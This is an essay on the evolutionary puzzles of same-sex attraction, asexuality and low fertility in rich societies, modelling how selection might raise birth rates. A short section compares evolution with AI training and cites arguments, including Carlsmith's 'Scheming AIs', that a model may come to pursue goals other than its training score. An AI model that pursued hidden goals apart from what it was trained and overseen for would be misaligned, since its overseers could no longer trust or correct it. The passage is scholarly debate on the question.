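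On one account, the last common ancestor of placental mammals probably did not show same-sex sexual behaviour, which would have appeared many times since. *Same-sex sexual behaviour and selection for indiscriminate mating* (2020) considers the possibility that the earliest sexual animals did not distinguish between the sexes. In its mathematical model, selection can maintain indiscriminate mating, because an animal that checks every partner carefully avoids some wasted effort but may also miss chances to reproduce. Both accounts could be true, since the behaviour could have been lost before mammals evolved and then regained.

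Chloë Coxshall and colleagues (2026) looked at primates in more detail, collecting records for 491 non-human species and finding same-sex sexual behaviour in 59. It was more common in species that live in dry places with little food, face more predators, or have complex societies. They suggested that it helps animals manage social tensions under pressure, but warned against applying their results to human sexual orientation, which they had not studied. The warning is justified, because most of the records describe brief mounting or touching by animals that also mate with the other sex. These animals may have as many offspring as any others, so their behaviour does not pose the same evolutionary puzzle as a lifelong, exclusive attraction.

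### Asexuality and not wanting children

Asexuality also seems to reduce reproduction, though the figures come from small samples. In the survey that Fořt used in 2026, 58 men who considered themselves asexual had 0.21 children on average, compared with 0.72 for straight men. The 32 asexual women had 0.38, compared with 0.74 for straight women. Most participants were young, and the asexual men were about three years younger than the straight men, so these gaps may change as the participants get older.

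Mutation could maintain a tendency towards asexuality if sexual attraction depends on many genes, since a mutation in any of them could disrupt it. Events before birth could also contribute, but having older brothers does not seem to make asexuality more likely. Fořt found no significant link between the two, though with so few people the study could have missed even a fairly large one. The UK Biobank study of birth order had far more people and also found no effect. However, it classified people by their sexual histories, so its asexual group may include many who felt attraction but never had a partner.

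Kin selection fits asexuality better than it fits same-sex attraction in one respect, because a helper who never wants a mate is more like the animals in which kin selection has produced helpers. Asexual men have on average half a child fewer than straight men, so an asexual man's help would have to produce about one extra niece or nephew to make up the difference. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether asexual people help their relatives more than others do. The 2025 study of sexlessness also did not show why the genetic variants it found persist in the population.

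The wish to have no children may have survived selection without any special mechanism. When couples could do little to limit births, genetic variants that made people reluctant to have children would have reduced the number they had only slightly, so the variants could have become more or less common by chance. They would have had a larger effect in the few people who could act on their reluctance, for instance by entering a convent.

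Reliable contraception has since caused carriers of such variants to have fewer children than other people, but selection has had only two or three generations to act on this difference. If a variant reduced its carriers' number of children by 1 per cent, its frequency would fall from 30 per cent to about 29.4 per cent after three generations.

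## Why do people in rich societies have fewer children than they could raise?

Biologists expect animals to produce more young when resources are plentiful. Couples in rich countries have more food, safer homes and healthier babies than nearly all their ancestors had, yet they have fewer children than they could raise. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of human social behaviour as a product of natural selection. Contraception makes small families easier to have, but it doesn't fully explain them, because couples who use it could still choose to have five or six children.

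Vining reviewed figures from modern urban societies and found that people with more wealth, success and measured ability generally had fewer children. The only exceptions were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. He pointed out that sociobiologists most often cited these generations to support their assumption that individuals use favourable conditions to leave more copies of their genes.

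Later studies of individuals have given mixed results. In Chile, women of higher social position had fewer children, according to *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*. But *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a Swedish study in which men born between 1951 and 1967 had more children if they had scored higher on the army's tests for conscripts. The trend over time is much clearer. Birth rates have fallen almost everywhere as countries have become richer.

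### From five children to fewer than two

As a country develops, fewer people die young, and some time later couples begin to have fewer children. Demographers call this the demographic transition. In most of Europe, the number of children per mother began to fall in the second half of the nineteenth century, from typically more than five to below three by about 1970. Since then, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, women have also started having children later. In Germany and Spain, they now have their first child at around thirty.

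The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if the current birth rate at each age held throughout her life. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?* (Aitken, 2024) dates the peak in the world rate to 1963 and cites a United Nations estimate that two-thirds of people now live in countries below the replacement level. The world rate has more than halved since the mid-twentieth century, according to *Who marries whom and intentions for second child*, which puts China's at about 1.1. *Fears and desires* gives an average of 1.43 in 2023 for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and reports that Türkiye's rate fell from 2.38 in 2001 to 1.48 in 2024. South Korea's was 0.72 in 2023, according to *Validation of the Mediating Effect of Parenting Stress*.

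These rates make families look somewhat smaller than they are, because the total fertility rate drops while women are postponing births. If every woman had two children but the average age at birth rose by a tenth of a year each year, the rate would be about 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8. But postponement can't account for most of the fall since the nineteenth century, because women who have finished having children have also had far fewer than their great-grandmothers did.

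### Is contraception the cause?

The simplest explanation is that births fell because contraception let couples have sex without conceiving. This follows from Elgar's view that no separate wish for children evolved. In 2000–2001, differences in contraceptive use accounted for about 78 per cent of the variation in birth rates between countries. But couples who want few children have more reason to use contraception, so the correlation does not show that contraception came first.

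Aitken gives two examples of birth rates that fell without modern contraception. Japan's was falling for decades before the government approved the contraceptive pill in 1999, and Albania's fell steeply between 1960 and 1990, although contraception was not legal there until 1992. The Albanian example is stronger, because Japanese couples had condoms and, from the late 1940s, legal abortion. Couples can also limit births by withdrawal, which Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, considers critical to many of the declines. In sub-Saharan Africa, women who use contraception often have more children than those who don't; couples can use it to space births as well as to stop having children.

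Aitken concludes that contraception enables low birth rates but is not the main reason for them. That seems right, since a couple who stop at two children must have some reason for not wanting a third.

### Fewer children with more spent on each

Parents may have fewer children because they want to do more for each one. The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1960 that parents care about both the number of their children and the children's "quality", an economists' term for things like health, education and earnings. As parents get richer, they may spend the extra money on the children they have instead of having more.

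In the 1940s the British ornithologist David Lack argued that selection favours the number of eggs that produces the most surviving young, which may be well below the largest number a bird can lay. If a pair can raise 90 per cent of four chicks, 75 per cent of six or 50 per cent of eight, an average of 3.6, 4.5 or 4 will survive, so six is best. Researchers have tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. The results are mixed, partly because raising a large brood also harms the parents. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) reports that kestrels with enlarged broods raised more young that season but were less likely to survive to breed again.

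The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan combined the two ideas in the 1990s. He argued that for most of human history, wealth and status helped people's children to survive and have children of their own. Selection therefore favoured parents who strove for both and adjusted their number of children to suit. Modern economies pay well for skills that take many years of schooling, so parents can keep spending on a child's education almost without limit. But nearly all children now survive, and few people are too poor to reproduce, so the extra spending no longer produces more grandchildren. On this account, small families result from a mismatch between the striving that selection favoured and modern conditions.

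This could also explain why rich parents do not have more children. In a British study, Lawson and Mace (2010) found that poorer and less educated mothers felt the cost of a second child most, while richer and better-educated mothers felt the cost of each later child most. The sociologist Douglas Downey suggests this is because the state pays for basic schooling however many children a family has. A third child adds little to the school costs of parents who rely on state schools, but raises those of parents already paying fees for two by half.

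### Status for oneself, and imitation

People may also give up children for their careers. Boyd and Richerson applied their theory of cultural evolution to this case in the 1980s. Far fewer people can run a company than can become parents, and those who win such positions will often have put off having children or had fewer. They are also more visible than other people, so many will copy them, and may copy their small families as well as their ambition.

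Colleran describes mathematical models of how this could work. In one, parents pass on a preference for education to their children, who then pick up a preference for small families from teachers. In another, a preference for few children spreads even though selection strongly favours large families, as long as people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. A third divides the population into groups in contact with one another. Less educated groups adopt small families from more educated ones, at a lower level of education than they would have needed in isolation. This result matches the historical pattern in which birth rates fell first among educated people and later among less developed neighbouring groups, especially if they shared a language or religion.

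The psychologist Lesley Newson and her colleagues put more weight on who people talk to. They propose that people are slightly more inclined to encourage relatives to have children than to encourage anyone else, as kin selection would favour. In a village where most conversations are with relatives, this bias could keep families large. Someone who leaves for a city to study and work talks less with relatives and more with friends and colleagues who have no genetic interest in her having children, so she hears less encouragement to have them. Over time, the family size that people consider normal would fall.

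However, relatives don't always encourage births. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that in some societies women who live near their husband's parents have more children, but women who live near their own parents have fewer. Newson's theory fits better with the large families of the Old Order Anabaptists, religious communities such as the Amish that live in the United States but keep largely to themselves.

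Imitation explains the spread of small families better than their origin. Colleran points out that the models typically assume that high-status people already have fewer children, and do not explain why. She suggests dividing the problem into the origin, spread and persistence of low birth rates, which may have different causes. For example, economic changes could have led some educated couples to have fewer children, and others could then have copied them. Consistent with this division, researchers have found strong signs of cultural transmission in populations late in the transition but have struggled to find them in populations where the transition has only begun.

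### Do small families lead to more descendants in the end?

Colleran compares the evolutionary explanations by asking whether each implies that low fertility is adaptive, meaning that it raises fitness under present conditions. The table shows her answers for the main explanations.

| Explanation | Why people have fewer children | Is it adaptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Contraception | Sex no longer leads to births | No |
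| Investment in skills (Kaplan) | Parents spend more on each child | No |
| Cultural parenthood (Richerson and Boyd) | People compete for prestigious positions | No |
| Weaker kin networks (Newson) | People hear less encouragement from relatives | No |
| Copying the successful | High-status people have small families | No |
| Competition between groups | Groups with low birth rates prosper, and others join or copy them | For the group but not the individual |
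| Social mobility | Fewer heirs are less likely to fall in rank | Yes |
| Long-term success of lineages | Richer descendants reproduce more or avoid dying out | Yes |

Unlike the others, the last two explanations predict that people with small families should eventually have more descendants than people with large ones, which researchers can test. To produce the same number of grandchildren, two rich children would each need to have twice as many children as each of four poorer ones. A smaller advantage could also be enough if it lasted. If every later generation of the smaller family had 10 per cent more children per person than the larger family, it would catch up after eight generations. But these descendants would have to stop limiting their families more than other people do.

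Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, looked for such an advantage in Sweden. They studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used population registers to find all their descendants born by the end of 2009. They also knew the social position of these people's parents and how many children the parents had, so they could compare small and large families over four generations.

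Small families brought social advantages. People from families with one or two children did better at school than those from families with seven or more, by a third of a standard deviation. Their incomes were a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and they were much more likely to go to university. These differences remained after adjustment for the parents' social position and were largest when that position was high. The advantages persisted among the grandchildren and great-grandchildren but became weaker. The size of the original family accounted for 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among the children, 1.1 per cent among the grandchildren and 0.3 per cent among the great-grandchildren.

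Descendants of small families had no such advantage in reproduction. Children from large families were somewhat more likely to die young, but in later generations, descendants of small families were no more likely than others to survive to sixteen or marry by forty, and they did not have more children. Parents with a high social position had fewer great-great-grandchildren by 2009, mainly because each generation had started having children later.

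Goodman and colleagues also estimated the fitness of each person born at the hospital. They calculated how many more children each living descendant could expect, given the descendant's sex, age and existing children, multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, and added up the results. A granddaughter who could expect two more children, for example, would add 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. The total rose in a straight line with family size, up to the largest families, among people from both higher and lower social positions. If a moderate number of children were best, it would have levelled off or fallen. Someone with four children also had roughly twice as many grandchildren as someone with two. The people in the study had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness.

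This is strong evidence against the idea that small families are adaptive in the long run. Earlier studies of men in New Mexico, American military personnel and German doctors support the same conclusion, though they followed only one further generation. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016) argue in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* that without such data, the claim that modern behaviour is mismatched is just an assumption. Evolutionary psychologists had sometimes dismissed this kind of research as "counting babies".

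The Swedish study does not rule out one version of the adaptive explanation. Some theorists think that rich lineages have an advantage in rare disasters, when poor families die out. Sweden had no famine or war on its soil between 1915 and 2009, so no such advantage could have appeared. But other researchers who modelled this possibility had great difficulty finding conditions in which lineages with few, late births would outlast those with many early ones. The Swedish researchers also counted only direct descendants, so they would have missed any help that people with few children gave to nieces and nephews.

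### Did earlier parents limit births for their children's sake?

If small families do not increase fitness now, Kaplan's explanation works only if the tendency behind them did in the past. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed studies of populations that had not yet gone through the transition, mostly farmers or herders. Children in larger families were often more likely to die, but the extra deaths rarely cancelled out the benefit of having more children. Only one study found that the parents with the most births had fewer surviving children than parents with somewhat fewer births. Among hunter-gatherers, researchers found no link between a mother's total number of births and her children's survival, although short gaps between births were dangerous among the !Kung of southern Africa.

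These studies may underestimate how much having many children harmed each child, because parents with more food can have more children and also feed them better. They may also overestimate the harm, because parents who lose a baby often have another to replace it. Still, the harm may have been small, because children in farming and foraging families started producing food early, grandparents and other relatives helped, and much of the danger came from diseases that parents could do little about however few children they had.

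Siblings reduced each other's chances of reproducing where families had property to pass on. In one part of rural Ethiopia, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children if they got their land from their parents. The number of brothers made little difference where the government had redistributed the land. Parents in such societies generally favoured one heir or kept some children from marrying, rather than having fewer children, much as Tibetan families sent younger sons to monasteries. They had good reason to have spare heirs because they could not know which children would survive.

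Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude that having fewer children in order to advance them is a radical change rather than just an extension of an old strategy. This is a problem for Kaplan if he means that people evolved a specific way of adjusting births to the cost of raising children. It is less of a problem if they evolved only a concern for their children's success and a general ability to plan, since parents could then respond to expenses their ancestors never faced, such as school fees.

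They also suggest that researchers have paid too much attention to what parents want for their children and too little to what people want for themselves. A woman may postpone having a baby until she has a degree, a secure job and a flat, and by forty have one child or none. This would explain why some people build a career and never become parents, which the desire to invest in children would not. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* adds that crowded cities and constant displays of wealth on social media may make people feel they have fallen behind and must catch up before starting a family. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who see fewer such displays have children sooner.

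### The children people want and do not have

Many people have fewer children than they want, which I have ignored so far. Mads Larsen, Leif Edward Ottesen Kennair and Maryanne Fisher, researchers in Norway and Canada, argue that low birth rates do not come from a dislike of having children. According to the Czech news site Parlamentní listy, which summarises their study, Norwegian women say they would like 2.4 children on average but have 1.4. European women want 2.2 on average, and those who have fewer than they intended most often say it is because they lack a suitable partner. Only 3 per cent of European women aged 18 to 40 consider a family without children ideal.

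Larsen and his colleagues think the main problem is that fewer people form lasting couples. The share of Norwegian women aged 20 to 34 who were not living with a partner doubled from 23 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 2022. They attribute this to women's independence. A woman who earns her own living does not need a husband's income, so she can wait for a man she really wants, and contraception lets her have relationships in the meantime without having children. Each woman's choice is sensible, but if many women wait, many will have fewer children than they hoped. The researchers call this the "Female Choice Fertility Paradox", according to *Big Brother Is a Bad Daddy*, an opinion column in WSJ Free Expression.

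Having no partner plausibly prevents many births, but there is weaker evidence that it is the main cause of low birth rates. Larsen and his colleagues acknowledge that the recent fall in births in Norway came from couples having fewer children, whereas in Australia and East Asia it came from more people being single. Some people may also be single partly because they do not want a family. Choosiness is only one possible reason why more people are single, and researchers have also proposed dating apps, political polarisation and economic inequality.

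The figures for wanted children also need caution. Larsen and his colleagues compare an American ideal of 2.7 children with a birth rate of 1.6, but the ideal may describe what people think a good family looks like, and the birth rate is lower while women are postponing births. A woman who wants no children herself might still say that two is ideal, which may partly explain why the 3 per cent figure is so much lower than the childfree share in surveys that asked people about their own plans.

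A birth rate of 1.4 children per woman doesn't show that women want only 1.4 children. The large families of the past don't show that people wanted them either, because couples had no reliable contraception. Better contraception, the cost of housing and the difficulty of finding a partner could therefore have reduced births even if people value children as much as ever.

But unmet wishes can explain only part of the fall in birth rates. If Norwegian women had all the children they say they want, their average would rise from 1.4 to 2.4, still less than half of the five or more once typical in Europe. People today apparently want far fewer children than they could raise, whether or not their ancestors wanted more.

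People may also have fewer children than they want because they value other things more. A woman may want three children but want a career, or a partner she loves, more. Asking her how many children she would like does not show what she would give up to have them. Larsen and his colleagues propose that governments experiment with giving women enough support to have children without a partner. If many single women who say they want a child then had one, this would suggest that a lack of money and help had been the obstacle. If few did, the others may have wanted a child only with the right partner, or wanted other things more.

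## How wide is the gap between fitness and human values, and will it last?

A woman who stops at one child because she wants her career more than a second child is not doing all she can for her fitness. The existence of more than eight billion humans does not show that people pursue fitness, because fitness is relative. Suppose that 500 people in a village carry one variant of a gene and 500 carry another, and that better farming doubles the population. If each variant now has 1,000 carriers, neither has gained on the other. Human population growth shows only that conditions suited humans in general.

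### Motives and outcomes

The gap between fitness and human motives is almost complete. One way to measure it is to look at acts that would spread a person's genes and bring no other reward. A healthy man could donate sperm to every clinic that would take it and have dozens of children whom other people would raise, but very few men are eager to do this. Couples who adopt spend years raising a child who carries neither partner's genes. Many people do prefer a child who is genetically theirs, and some go through long fertility treatment to have one. But they usually stop at one or two, which they wouldn't do if they wanted to spread as many copies of their genes as possible.

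The gap is smaller when measured by outcomes, and its size depends on the benchmark. Most adults in the Michigan surveys had children or planned to, so ordinary desires still usually lead to reproduction. The gap looks much wider when measured against the number of children that would maximise fitness, which was far above the average family size in the Swedish study by Goodman and colleagues.

Some of this gap is older than modern contraception. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (Henneberg and Rühli, 2026) compares a rural Catholic community in nineteenth-century Poland, where women had about six children, with the Hutterites, who tried to have many and averaged about ten. The paper attributes such differences to withdrawal and periodic abstinence, though later marriage could also have contributed.

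### Evolution as a comparison for training AI

Writers on AI disagree about whether motives or outcomes matter more, because some compare evolution with AI training. Selection changed human genes according to one criterion, fitness, much as training adjusts a model according to a score. If people ended up caring about things other than fitness, an AI might end up caring about things other than its score.

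In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that natural selection did not make people want genetic fitness itself. Most people care about proxies for fitness, such as love, friendship and family, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but not about genes as such. Whenever technology has offered people more of what they like, including sex without reproduction, they have accepted it. Soares and Yudkowsky think people may one day be able to give up their genomes for longer and healthier lives.

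In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell measures success by counting copies of the genes that define humans. By that count, humans are enormously successful, whereas the disaster people fear from AI would score zero. This is a fair reply to the view that a difference between criterion and motive must end in total failure. But the count is for the whole species, so it can't show whether people pursue fitness relative to one another.

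In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects the argument that because human abilities suddenly outran what evolution had built in, the abilities of AIs will outrun their training. He argues that human abilities took off when culture began to preserve what people learned, most of which had previously died with them, and that AI training has no similar bottleneck to remove. If he is right, the human case is a poor guide to AI, but the gap between fitness and human values is no smaller.

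Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines that technology stops changing while selection continues. The people who came to dominate might value spreading their genes for its own sake. They might also do it as a means to another goal, or just have ordinary desires, such as a love of babies, that lead to many children under those fixed conditions. Selection could therefore close the gap in outcomes without making anyone value fitness itself.

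### How fast could selection raise the number of children?

The breeders' formula, heritability times the advantage of the selected parents, gives a rough estimate of how fast selection could close the gap in outcomes. For the number of children, this advantage exists even if nobody chooses the parents, because people with large families are the parents of more of the next generation.

In a hypothetical group of ten women, three have no children, one has one, four have two, one has three and one has four. They have 16 children in total, an average of 1.6 each. If every child is asked how many children their mother had, one will answer 1, eight will answer 2, three will answer 3 and four will answer 4, for an average of 42/16, or about 2.6. The average child's mother therefore has about one more child than the average woman.

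In general, let m be the mean number of children and V the variance. A woman with n children is counted n times when her children answer, so their answers average the mean of n² divided by m. The mean of n² is V + m², because variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The children's answers therefore average m + V/m, which exceeds the population mean by V/m. Multiplying by heritability, h², gives the expected change in one generation:

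R = h² × V/m

If the heritability of number of children is 0.1, and the mean and variance are both 1.6, the average rises by R = 0.1 × 1.6/1.6 = 0.1 child per generation. At that rate, an average of 1.6 would reach the replacement level of about 2.1 in five generations, or 150 years if a generation lasts thirty years. Reaching the Hutterites' average of ten would take 84 generations, or about 2,500 years.

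The calculation holds only if genetic effects add up, the figures apply to fathers as well as mothers, and children from large families are as likely as others to survive and find partners. The same genetic variants must also raise the number of children in every generation, and heritability must stay the same. Above all, nothing else that affects family size can change, including housing prices and attitudes to parenthood.

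Dividing R by m gives the proportional change, h² × V/m². Geneticists call V/m² the opportunity for selection, because it measures how unequally people reproduce, which limits how fast selection can act. Henneberg and Rühli report that it was 0.26 in a Polish village between 1828 and 1875 and 0.10 among schoolteachers in a small Polish town in 1978. They argue that birth control reduces it by making families more alike, but there were only 31 teachers, and their families were unusually similar. In the example with a mean and variance of 1.6, it is 1.6/2.56, or 0.63, more than twice the figure for the village. So even when the average family is small, selection can be stronger than when nearly everyone had a large family, if many people have no children while others have three or four.

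### How heritable is the number of children?

In an early estimate, from 1930, the statistician Ronald Fisher put the heritability of family size at about 0.4. He found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had had, and 0.11 more for each additional child her grandmother had had. Genes would produce this halving, because a woman shares half of her genes with her mother and a quarter with her grandmother. However, upbringing could produce the same pattern if each daughter took on about half of her mother's attitude to family size.

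Twin studies can partly separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews heritability estimates that mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.4 for modern populations. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* (Mikhailova, 2023) gives a range of 0.14 to 0.46 across studies, but reports that common genetic variants accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation among British and Dutch women. The figure of 0.1 used above is therefore cautious.

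| Heritability | Gain per generation, if V = m | Time to rise from 1.6 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 child | 150 years |
| 0.2 | 0.2 child | 75 years |
| 0.3 | 0.3 child | 50 years |
| 0.4 | 0.4 child | 38 years |

If daughters resembled their mothers only because of shared genes, the correlation between their numbers of children would be about half the heritability. A heritability of 0.1 would give a correlation of 0.05. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes a nineteenth-century study of British upper-class families that found a correlation of 0.21 in one group of mothers and daughters and 0.04 in another. With correlations this low, it would be hard to predict a daughter's family size from her mother's, but even a weak resemblance can matter over many generations.

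### Predictions of a recovery

Demographers have often assumed that birth rates stay low after a country goes through the demographic transition. *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?* (Burger and DeLong, 2016) calls this assumption highly suspect, because genes partly influence family size and people respond to changing social and ecological conditions.

A recovery could also occur without genetic change, if children learn from their parents how many children to want. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, built two models of such learning. In the first, everyone inherits a preference for a large or a small family, but can act on it only if at least one of their role models already lives that way. Colleran notes that 80 per cent of the population prefer small families at the start. Nearly everyone still has a large family, because few role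 models have small ones.

A rough calculation shows why births then fall quickly. If one person in a thousand has a small family and everybody has ten role models, about 1 per cent of people have a role model with a small family. Four-fifths of these people want a small family themselves, so 0.8 per cent of the next generation have one. By then almost 8 per cent of people have such a role model, and a generation later nearly half do.

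The same inheritance eventually reverses the fall in birth rates. Suppose that people who prefer large families have four children, the others have two, and each child inherits one parent's preference. If people who prefer small families outnumber the others 4:1 when everybody becomes able to act on their preference, the ratio falls to 2:1 after one generation, then to 1:1, 1:2 and 1:4. The Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014) describes a simulation by researchers, run for 25 generations, in which birth rates fell at first and then rose again.

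In the second model, new lifestyles keep appearing and some children differ from their parents. Birth rates again fall and then rise, but not to their original level. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low birth rates can last only if new lifestyles associated with having few children keep appearing. A preference for small families spreads easily among people who have not yet encountered it, but each generation contains more children of people who encountered it and had large families anyway.

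Collins and Page added genetic inheritance to the United Nations' population projections. The UN model they started from assumes that birth rates in countries past the transition fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeders' formula, a heritability of 0.3 and a Poisson distribution of family sizes, in which the ratio of variance to mean is always 1. The average number of children therefore rises by 0.3 per generation, or 0.05 every five years.

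By 2100 this small change makes a considerable difference. Europe's total fertility rate is 2.46 in Collins and Page's median projection, compared with 1.83 in the UN model, and North America's is 2.67 compared with 1.85. The world has 12.4 billion people instead of 11.3 billion. They estimate a less than 5 per cent chance that world population stops growing this century. The world's total fertility rate still falls in their projection, from 2.52 to 2.21, because many countries had not completed the demographic transition. Collins and Page warn that cultural or environmental changes could speed up the recovery or delay it.

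### Why the recovery may not come

Such changes can easily be larger than the effect of selection. Türkiye's birth rate fell by 0.9 between 2001 and 2024, or about 0.2 every five years. That is four times as fast as the rise Collins and Page predict for countries past the transition. Türkiye was still completing its transition for part of that time, but births have also fallen in countries that completed it long ago, such as Finland.

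Collins and Page argue that further shocks may have less effect on births. People in rich countries already control their births almost completely, nearly all their children survive, and women work almost as much as men. Some people still have large families despite these changes, so it would take a different kind of change to reduce births among their descendants. That argument is reasonable for old pressures, but people keep inventing new things to do with their lives. Collins and Page themselves mention virtual reality so attractive that it changes how people spend time together.

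A change in conditions can also alter which genes lead people to have more children. Vogl, an economist, argues that more skilled parents had larger families than others before the transition and smaller ones once it began. A variant that helped people acquire skills would have spread in the earlier period and become rarer in the later one. The gain in each generation therefore has to be multiplied by the genetic correlation between the number of children people have under the old and new conditions. If that correlation is 0.5, a gain of 0.1 child shrinks to 0.05. If it is negative, selection in one generation lowers births in the next.

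The resemblance between parents and children in family size seems to change over time. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after adjustment for socioeconomic differences, the link between the size of the family a woman grew up in and her own number of children was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. The paper also notes that most earlier studies of other countries had found the link stable or growing, so the French decline may not be typical.

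### Children who leave the high-fertility group

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, in *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, object that a group can have more children than others and still have too few to replace itself. Among women born between 1950 and 1989, the average number of births by age thirty fell in 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries they studied. It also fell in all sixteen groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a city. These declines could partly reflect women having children later, but Arenberg and colleagues found similar declines at later ages among the older generations.

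In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but the share of Americans who say they are religious fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019, so many children of religious parents must have left religion. Completed family size also fell by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and women born in the 1970s. These trends count against some writers' prediction that the descendants of religious women will take over the population.

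Arenberg and colleagues use a simple model to show why such losses matter. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 per cent of the daughters stay in the group. A hundred women then have 120 daughters, of whom 96 stay, so the group shrinks unless at least four outsiders join. In one of their examples, the other women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters switch to the high-fertility group. Once each group's share of the population has settled, this adds fewer than three women for every hundred in the high-fertility group, so the whole population still shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation. Yet women from large families would tend to have large families themselves.

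Whether such a group grows depends on how many children its women have and how many of those children stay. If each woman has three daughters, the group grows as long as more than a third of the daughters stay, so a community like the Hutterites could keep growing even if many left. The model also fits customs better than genes. A daughter who leaves a strict religious community may choose to have a smaller family, but she still carries any genetic variants that made her parents want many children, and she can pass them on outside the community. Arenberg and colleagues acknowledge that fixed chances of switching do not fit standard genetics, though they also give an example with two sexes in which the chances change.

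Their objection is therefore strongest against the prediction that populations must start growing again. It does not show that selection has no effect on births. If genes matter, selection would still make average fertility higher than it would otherwise have been, even if fertility were below replacement and falling either way. Arenberg and colleagues cite work by Vogl suggesting that such effects have been small in the past.

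### Is heritability now close to zero?

If genetic differences no longer affected how many children people have, selection could not raise births. Henneberg and Rühli claim that effective birth control has brought the heritability of fertility to near zero, because couples now decide how many children to have on economic grounds. At a heritability of 0.01, selection would take fifty generations to raise the average number of children from 1.6 to 2.1.

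They argue for this claim but do not measure it, and the one estimate they cite, from a study of birth intervals, is about 0.15. Their argument is plausible for fecundity, because a woman who could have had twelve children and a woman who could have had six can both stop at two. But genes may also affect how much a woman wants a third child or how reliably she takes the pill, and birth control makes those differences matter more, as Kohler and his colleagues argued about the Danish twins.

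Aitken (2024) suggests in *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* that low birth rates may weaken selection against poor fecundity. If medicine helps people with harmful variants to have children, those variants can accumulate. Based on this argument, Henneberg and Rühli also calculate that everyone could be unable to conceive naturally by about 2300.

The calculation seems to contain a basic mistake. In every generation, it adds the square root of (mutation rate ÷ strength of selection) to the share of infecund people for each of ten genes. With a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 and full selection, that is about 0.3 per cent per gene. But for a recessive variant, this formula gives the share of gene copies that carry the variant, and only people with two such copies are infecund. At a frequency of 0.3 per cent, that is about one person in 100,000. Weaker selection could still reduce fecundity,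 but far more slowly than predicted.

### What kind of people would selection favour?

Studies of DNA give more direct evidence that genes still affect how many children people have. In 2023 Iain Mathieson and his colleagues published a search for genetic variants associated with having more children, or with having none, among 785,604 people of European descent. They found 43 places in the genome with such variants, as Mikhailova reports, and confirmed 35 of them in a separate sample of 34,367 Finnish women. Most such variants have tiny effects, so the number of places does not show how fast selection is working.

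Many of these places are also associated with reproductive timing, including the ages at puberty and menopause, or with sex hormones and endometriosis, a painful disease that can reduce fertility. The strongest association with childlessness was in CADM2, a gene active in the brain that other researchers have linked to risky behaviour. Another place affects how the body makes certain fatty acids, and a comparison with ancient DNA suggested that selection there had continued in the same direction for several thousand years. Selection for an earlier puberty or a different fat metabolism could increase births without making anyone want a child more.

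Other studies have looked at polygenic scores for behaviour. Among 348,595 British people of European descent, those with higher scores for education and income had fewer children, while those with higher scores for extraversion, depression and attention deficit disorder had more. Among 129,808 Icelanders, people with higher scores for education also had fewer children, but the association disappeared when the researchers excluded the children of very young parents. Mathieson and colleagues found no selection against education in their much larger sample. Mikhailova describes the evidence as conflicting, and warns that people who volunteer for such studies are better educated than average.

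The Icelandic result suggests that at least some selection works through early births, many of which may be unplanned. If so, a genetic variant that makes people careless with contraception could spread as easily as one that makes them long for a baby. Genes also seem to influence people's wishes. Collins and Page cite an American study that put the heritability of desires, ideals and expectations about family size at between 0.24 and 0.76. When people use methods such as the coil, which they don't have to remember, carelessness leads to fewer births, and the wish for children should account for more of the remaining differences in family size. Over many generations, selection might then make people keener to be parents. They would want children to love and bring up, but could be as indifferent as people are now to how many copies of their genes exist.

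## Is someone who lacks an evolved drive less human, or disordered?

Even if selection made most people more eager to have children, some would still not want any, and a few would feel no sexual attraction. A man of forty might never have been attracted to anyone, want no children and be content with his life. Someone might say that he lacks part of human nature, or that something in him isn't working properly. These are separate claims, because a person can have a disorder and still be fully human, as people with diabetes are.

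### What belongs to human nature?

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) defend a universal human nature, meaning the psychological mechanisms and developmental programmes that all humans share. They have to reconcile this with the fact that nearly everyone has a unique set of genes. They argue that a complex mechanism needs many genes, which sexual reproduction shuffles in every generation. Suppose that a mechanism needs ten genes and half the population carries the right version of each. If people inherit the ten independently, only one person in 1,024 has them all. A complex mechanism can therefore last only if nearly everybody carries the genes for it.

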